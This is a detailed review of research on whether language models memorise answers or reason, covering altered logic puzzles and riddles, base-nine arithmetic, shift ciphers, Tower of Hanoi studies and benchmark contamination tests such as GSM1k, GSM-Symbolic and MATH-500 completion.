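The gap between encoding and knowing comes partly from how the two are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. Other comparisons in the study don't depend on this difference. Models generally did worse on questions that reversed the order in the Wikipedia text, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. A model that can recognise the right answer must have stored something about the connection, even if it can't produce the answer unaided.

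Facts from little-read Wikipedia pages showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of them, compared with 99.5% of facts from popular pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So when a model's accuracy rises with how often phrases appear in its training text, this may be because common facts are easier to recall, rather than because the model never stored the rare ones.

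The same uncertainty affects the weight-removal results. The edited OLMo model may have lost many of its facts, or it may have kept them and lost the means of retrieving them. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* makes a similar point about people with Alzheimer's disease, whose arithmetic depends on both stored facts and the ability to retrieve them. Putting the original Wikipedia text before each question might help distinguish these two possibilities in a language model.

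### Generalising from facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can use facts in new ways even after learning them in a form with no meaning. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations. For the relation "mother", the model learned to produce "Cody Ross" after "Gene Finley" and a meaningless symbol. Every pair for that relation used the same symbol, and nothing in the training indicated that it stood for "mother".

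After 20 passes through these pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, answered ordinary questions about them correctly only 36% of the time. Wu and colleagues then trained it for one more pass on half of the pairs in each relation, using a single form of question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its accuracy across ten other ways of asking rose to 76%. When it was asked the training question about the pairs they had left out, the average probability it gave to the right name rose from 0.18 to 0.79. After a similar experiment with ten forms of English question, it could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

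In an experiment with 100 invented facts about authors, more thorough memorisation led to better generalisation. After three passes of rote learning, the model had not memorised all the pairs, and after the second stage it answered 35% of newly worded questions correctly. With 20 passes, it answered 98% correctly. Even when the second stage used only one fact and one form of question, it answered 76% correctly.

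No rule implies that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross, so the answer is still memorised, but the model generalises the way of reaching it. Once it has linked the symbol to the idea of a mother, it can use what it has already learned about how people ask who someone's mother is. The experiment therefore shows less about learning from scratch, because Qwen had learned English and the other languages before it was trained on the invented names.

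The model was much less successful when it had to combine or reverse the facts. Wu and colleagues trained it on who was whose mother and where one of the two had studied, then asked questions that required both facts. Accuracy was 14% with either no rote learning of the first set or 15 passes, and 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version, it rose only from 8% to 16%. The model answered correctly 95% of the time when the question included both facts, so it could combine them, but it did so much less often when it had to recall them from memory.

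## Logic puzzles and familiar tasks with changed rules

Outside researchers can test a commercial model by altering a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong but the same method still works. A model that recalls its answers should then fail, often by giving the old answer. The test doesn't require tracing the model's answers to its training documents or deleting its weights, which outside researchers usually can't do. Logic puzzles suit this test because a computer can generate thousands of them, change one detail in each, and calculate the new solution.

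### One word in a logic puzzle

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example with two characters. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

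If Zoey is a knight, Zoey's statement is true and Oliver is a knave. If Zoey is a knave, the statement is false and Oliver is a knight. Either way, exactly one of them is a knight. Oliver's statement is equivalent to this, so it is true. Oliver is therefore the knight and Zoey the knave.

If the last word of Oliver's statement becomes "knight", he is claiming that the two are of the same kind. Zoey's statement still implies that they differ, so Oliver is lying and both roles switch. The reasoning takes the same steps as before, but anyone who repeated the old answer from memory would get both people wrong.

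Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used such changes to measure memorisation. They generated puzzles with two to eight people and wrote a program that replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the solution always changed. Their memorisation score is

score = A × (1 − C),

where A is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves, and C is the share of those that it still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 40 of the 90 after the change. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

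An unreliable solver with no memory of the puzzles also gets a positive score. If a model had an independent 70% chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered, it would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It is therefore more informative to compare scores on puzzles the model trained on with scores on similar puzzles it has never seen.

### Memorising and learning at the same time

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. Each training set contained 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people, except that two-person sets had 200 because there are few distinct two-person puzzles. They trained some models on only the puzzles and answers, and others on worked solutions as well. Training ran through the set 50 times for Llama and five times for GPT-4o mini.

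GPT-4o mini solved nearly every training puzzle with three or five people. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles and were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. By this measure, the models had memorised many of the puzzles.

The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would get all eight roles right once in 256 attempts. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this kind, so the model can't have stored the answers.

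As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, even though it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. For example, a model that solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and fails 16 of those after the change scores 0.16. If it later solves all 100 and fails 50 after the change, its score rises to 0.5, although the share it fails has dropped from 80% to 50%. Some of the rise in Llama's score therefore comes from solving more puzzles.

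For further evidence, Xie and colleagues trained probes on Llama's internal activity to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones. The best probes were almost perfect, but the team scored them on the same 400 statements it had used for training, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. Probes did much worse on the original Llama's activity, and that difference is better evidence than the high accuracy alone.

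In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, Llama improved on new puzzles even though every answer it was trained on was wrong. Xie and colleagues made each wrong answer by switching the roles of a random number of people, and they suggest that the model learned from the roles that remained correct. However, if every number of switches was equally likely, an average of three of the five roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. GPT-4o mini improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

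Even within a single kind of puzzle, the fine-tuned models still solved some puzzles after a change but failed on others. A simple classifier, given the text of the puzzles and solutions, could partly predict which three-person puzzles the models would still solve. It scored between 0.63 and 0.79 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

When one change to the puzzles made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got hardly any right, although a solver could use the usual definitions and then swap every role at the end. Whatever method the models had learned seems to have depended on knights being truthful.

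Without fine-tuning, the best ordinary models of 2024 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. Researchers now also train models on these puzzles. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses 1,000 at each size from three to seven people, chosen partly because they were unlikely to be in the original training data. As more developers do the same, models will be more likely to have already trained on such puzzles, so a high score on unaltered ones will be weaker evidence of general reasoning.

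### Adding in base nine

A tester can also change the rules of a whole task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven kinds of task, each in its usual form and with one assumption changed. The changed tasks included the programming language Python with list items numbered from 1 instead of 0, guitars with unusual tunings, melodies moved to another key, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

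Their arithmetic task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so 27 means two nines and seven units. To add 27 and 62, you first add 7 and 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100, whereas in base ten it would be 89. The procedure is the one children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

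A model might answer 89 because it overlooked the instruction about the base. As a control, Wu and colleagues asked the models for the whole number after a given one. In base nine, 10 comes after 8 and 20 after 18. A model that gets this right but fails the addition has understood the new rule, at least superficially, but has trouble applying it.

The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions.

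People who understand arithmetic also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had little practice with it, so the lower scores don't show that the models had memorised ordinary sums. A structural model can also be specific to base ten. For example, the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J help find the last digit of a sum in base ten but not in base nine. Wu and colleagues chose their bases to keep the difficulty similar, but the models would have had less practice in any base other than ten.

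*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) raises a different limitation. The test always gives the model the new rule, so the model never has to infer a hidden fact from an outcome and then work out what would have happened under other conditions. On school word problems, GPT-4o got 93.1% right when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to infer a hidden fact.

### Common and rare ciphers

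Shift ciphers can separate difficulty from familiarity. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, explain that internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials. A shift of 2 is much rarer, but easier than a shift of 13 for someone counting through the alphabet.

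In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were better at decoding messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet than messages shifted 2 places. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for message length and the probability of the text. The larger shift should have been harder because it takes more steps, so familiarity with a shift of 13 is the better explanation.

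A year later, the same researchers tested o1 and found that most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had gone (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It still used far more tokens on the rare version. Differences in accuracy also returned on harder items. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. It also decoded messages more accurately with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden message was improbable text.

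The probability of the message had a large effect by itself. With shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable, even though the decoding rule was the same and the model need not have seen any of the messages before. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to language models learning by predicting likely text. A decoder biased towards likely sentences is using a heuristic rather than memorised answers. It will usually be right, but it will wrongly change a message that really is strange into a more likely one.

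*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tries to improve performance on rare cipher shifts by giving models a general strategy for the task. It reports larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones, but GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10, often because it misplaced "s" and "t", the 19th and 20th letters. A model can follow the right method and still fail because it has a fact wrong, such as a letter's position in the alphabet.

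### Famous puzzles made easy

A changed task may be harder than the original, so some researchers have made the changed version easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

One logic puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both number zero, so their difference would be zero. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps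 of 3, so the chameleons cannot all end up the same colour.

The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off and turn maroon, leaving all the chameleons maroon. o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it went through the argument about remainders from the original puzzle and never described the pairing.

GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the famous puzzles and only 19.6% of the easy versions. OpenAI's later model o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. To check that the models could handle the easy reasoning, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the easy puzzles. The chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet. These are some of the scores on those 64 puzzles, in percent:

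| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the reworded puzzles than on the easy versions, which suggests that resemblance to a famous puzzle caused many of the errors. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer wording, since language models drafted the reworded puzzles. The difference for o3 was only about three puzzles, and o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals.

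*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 people tested averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions.

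Fascendini and colleagues also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that remembered a riddle better were more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that remembered answers interfered. The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and people who know a riddle might make the same mistake.

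The gap varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right and had the smallest gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. In Malek and colleagues' experiment, models that reasoned before answering generally did better on the easy versions, so the 2026 gap may be smaller when models reason first.

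### The Illusion of Thinking

Unlike riddles, which have short answers, some puzzles require a long series of moves, and the point at which a model goes wrong may hint at how it was solving them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could vary.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there.

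Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. With ten, it made around 100 correct moves before its first error. But it failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, making only about four correct moves before its first error. Shojaee and colleagues point out that there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 moves, the number needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which are probably rare on the web.

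Another possible explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi requires no search. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg further round in the same direction, and between those moves only one other move is legal. A solver who knows this method and avoids slips could make a hundred correct moves without having memorised a list of them. In River Crossing with a small boat, a solver has to choose between several crossings at each stage, and some lead to a dead end.

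Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, so the models failed for some reason other than not knowing what to do next.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) began as a joke, and the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it, but the reply correctly pointed out that the Apple researchers had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The researchers removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, where they argue that their conclusion still holds because the models had already failed with three pairs.

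*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat that held two, or with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The crossing with 100 pairs is easier than it sounds, because a boat for four holds two complete pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. The puzzles with four or five pairs take far fewer moves but have few routes to a solution, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

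Lawsen also objected that the models had to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available were enough for only about 12 disks, and some models stopped early and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so a model may write one from memory.

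Output limits can't explain most of the failures. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the solution was still well within the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks.

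A sudden collapse can also result from small, occasional slips. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of a perfect solution is

p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

With p = 0.995, the chance of making every move correctly is 86% for five disks, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for different numbers of opening moves in the ten-disk puzzle. The disks were labelled in random order, so a memorised list of moves would have been wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the fall fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

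A constant error rate doesn't fit all of the Apple results, however. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around the fortieth move, yet it almost always completed the 31 moves for five disks. It also failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten. The chance of a mistake on each move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, perhaps because the model has more disks to track.

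In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Their study is only a rough guide, because they labelled any answer "collapse" if it was incomplete or their program could not read it, which again mixes reasoning problems with output problems. Their worked example of a water-jug puzzle also stops one step short of the solution.

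Still, the results suggest that River Crossing is no longer especially hard for the strongest models. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved it reliably as the puzzles grew, while the other four models often failed. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro thus did well on the rarer puzzle but failed the famous one at that level, and DeepSeek did the reverse. If the models relied mainly on having seen a puzzle before, both should have done better on the Tower of Hanoi.

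## Mathematics and programming tests that models may have seen

Xie and colleagues could generate as many new logic puzzles as they needed. The standard tests of mathematics and programming are fixed lists of questions, and most have been on the web for years, often with worked solutions. Contamination makes a score on such a test ambiguous. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the questions and has a probability s of solving each of the others. Its score is

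m + (1 − m)s.

A model could score 80% by solving 80% of the questions without recalling any answers, or by recalling the answers to half of them and solving 60% of the rest.

A model may be able to solve a test question even if the question was in its training data. Models don't memorise everything they train on, and a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this misses translations and reworded copies. Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look in a model's answers for signs that it trained on the test.

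### A new test to match an old one

GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, includes 1,319 for testing. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a matching test that no model could have seen. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem independently, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. After these and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

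A lower score on GSM1k would not be good evidence of memorisation if its questions were harder than GSM8K's. To compare the two tests, the researchers asked people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set with four GSM8K problems. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested models that predate GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two tests, but this is weak evidence, since GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

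These are some of the results, in percent. The last column gives the drop with a different prompt, which had other worked examples and another answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
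| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With tests of this size, chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points. The choice of prompt also affects the difference. DeepSeek-Math-7B did three points better on the new questions with one prompt and six points worse with the other. Individual figures are therefore unreliable, but some families of models, such as Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size.

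Even the models with the largest drops solved many new problems. Phi-2's score fell by six points, but it still got half of GSM1k right. In the formula above, memory raises the score on the old test by m(1 − s), so Phi-2's drop would mean it recalled about 13% of the GSM8K answers. If GPT-4o had recalled the same share, its score would have risen by less than one point, because it could already solve 93% of the problems. A matching test therefore can't detect memorisation of problems that a model could solve anyway.

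Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops in the strongest models. Their developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that having seen the test doesn't matter. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

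"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy on newly written questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data is public, assigned the text a high probability and had little or no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with artificially generated solutions, which may have taught it the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The size of a drop therefore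 doesn't show by itself whether a model trained on the test questions.

A matching test also becomes less reliable once it is published, because new models can train on it too. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

### New names and numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In one GSM8K problem, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 plus $25, or $31. If the call is changed to 40 minutes, the answer becomes $21.

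In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates of this kind and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the new sets, or above it. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored only negligibly lower on the new sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

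The scores also varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this surprising, because every version of a question requires the same reasoning. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

The variation is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving any question and remembers none of them. Its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18. The range would be smaller if the model always solved some questions and always failed others, but a range of 12 to 15 points is not surprising for an unreliable solver.

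Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models. Their statistical analysis gave each template its own difficulty, because the 50 versions of one question are not independent tests. Only eight of the 20 models scored significantly differently on the new versions than on the originals.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. Four of the eight models did worse on questions with larger numbers, and when they corrected for this, the difference between old and new versions remained significant in only four models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. The researchers found no better explanation for the results of Gemma 2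 9B and Mathstral 7B than patterns learned from the training data.

This reanalysis weakens the original claim without refuting it. If none of the models had been affected, about one of the 20 would have passed the usual threshold for significance by chance, so eight is many more than expected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could also go undetected. But the scores of 21 of 25 models changing in the same direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If these happened to be easier than the new versions, most models' scores would have dropped even without memorisation. The reanalysis covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

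In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Recalling an old answer can't explain the 185, because the question had new numbers. The models seem to have used a heuristic that every number in a word problem matters, which is usually true of school problems.

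### Finishing a question from its first part

A more direct way to look for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can produce the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on several collections of mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems that have been public since 2021. The AIME is an American school competition with new problems every year. The study also used a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, months after the model's release.

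The first column of figures gives the percentage of questions for which the model reproduced the remaining text exactly after seeing the first 60%. The second shows how often it also answered correctly from that 60%, and the third shows how often it answered correctly from the full question.

| Test | Rest of question restored | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from full question |
|---|---|---|---|
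| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B restored only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions, so their endings are not easy to guess, and Qwen had almost certainly trained on many of the questions. Qwen restored none of the questions in the newer tests, which shows that it can't generally predict how a competition problem will end. Shorter endings are easier to guess, however. Given 80% of each question, Qwen restored 17% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama 10%, although neither model could have seen them.

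The right answers are harder to interpret. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B restored a problem from a smaller share of its text. The problem asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The model then worked through it and got the right answer, 7. It must have remembered the question, but it could have solved the restored problem without remembering the answer. The test is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a question, but much weaker evidence that it has memorised the answer.

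Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite much of MATH-500, but it also has a limited ability to solve problems it cannot have memorised. Its 16.7% on AIME 2025 is only five problems out of 30, and it averaged 6.9% over 16 further attempts at each problem. For a larger sample, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, 1,000 of each length. The Qwen models did well on short expressions and gradually worse on longer ones, as expected if a model calculates each step with some chance of error.

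A model that fails to complete the questions may still have been trained on them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base, a later model, reproduced the rest for 43.6% of them. The version that Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions did so for only 7.4%. The extra training probably made the model less likely to continue an unfinished question, without removing what it had learned from the test.

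### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

The Qwen models' familiarity with MATH-500 misled researchers who were studying reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several groups reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics with very little correct feedback, and one found that it improved even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. If random rewards could really teach mathematics, the content of the feedback would hardly matter.

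Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement on MATH-500 and found that much of it came from the format of the questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% when it received the questions as plain text but only 50.6% in a chat format. Training in the chat format mostly raised the score to the level the model had already reached with plain text.

The researchers also trained the model on random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, rewarding each answer by how close it was to the true value. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these mostly disappeared at ten steps. Performance collapsed when the rewards were reversed.

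Their explanation for the effect of random rewards depends on a limit in the training method. If an update raises a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value, the method pushes it back down, and if an update lowers it below 0.8 times that value, the method pushes it back up. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two corrections roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 would include memorised answers.

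This account is plausible, but a model can also be confident because it knows how to solve a problem, and random rewards would strengthen those answers too. The arithmetic expressions are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 because they require long decimal calculations and the researchers had to use a different kind of reward. Newly written competition problems would have made a fairer comparison. Still, the experiments remove the main reason to believe that random rewards teach mathematical reasoning, because the evidence for this came largely from tests the model had already seen.

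### Guessing a hidden answer option

In another check, used with multiple-choice tests, the tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the missing one. A model can find the right answer by knowing the subject, but that knowledge shouldn't let it work out exactly which wrong answers an examiner chose.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether six models could reproduce a hidden answer option in 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. On average, the models reproduced the option word for word 14.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, at 21.4%.

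The researchers assume that a model with no memory of the test would almost never succeed. This is doubtful, because some wrong options can be guessed from the others. If three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither I nor II". The researchers did not repeat the experiment on newly written questions, which would have shown how often this happens. Some of the 14.2% probably reflects memory, but it is impossible to say how much.

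The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less reliable. It includes any guess that shares at least half its words with the hidden option. It also includes results from a second task, in which the models had to supply a word missing from the question. They were right 47.4% of the time, but people can often fill such gaps in sentences they have never read.

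DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a scoring fault. It never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. In a separate experiment, it answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that R1 stores the ideas in the questions without their wording. More likely, their program misread its answers, perhaps by comparing the hidden option with R1's long reasoning text, which would contain many of the same words.

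The researchers also searched the web for the 513 questions and found 13.8% of them with substantially the same wording and the correct answer. This measures how exposed the test is but doesn't show which questions any model has memorised.

### Programming tests

Renaming the variables in a program does not change what it does. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this to look for memorisation in eight open models designed for programming, on 19 collections of test problems. They made five levels of change, renaming more and more variables in tasks that started from a program and rewording the description more and more heavily in tasks that started from English. The models gave three answers at each level.

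Their measure, sensitivity, is the largest fall in performance from one level to the next. If a model's average scores were 0.90, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.40, for example, its sensitivity would be 0.40. A model that has memorised a problem should fail suddenly once the wording no longer matches, while a model that understands it should decline gradually or not at all. The results varied widely between tasks:

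| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Summarising code in English | below 0.3 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.2–0.4 |
| Writing tests for a program | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing faulty programs | 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, 0.5–0.8 on the others |
| Finding security flaws | below 0.1 on CVEFixes, 0.4–0.8 on the others |

The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, far higher than the other models' sensitivity. This fits the theory well, because StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data. But they had also included another collection, CodeContests, and StarCoder's sensitivity on that one was not unusually high.

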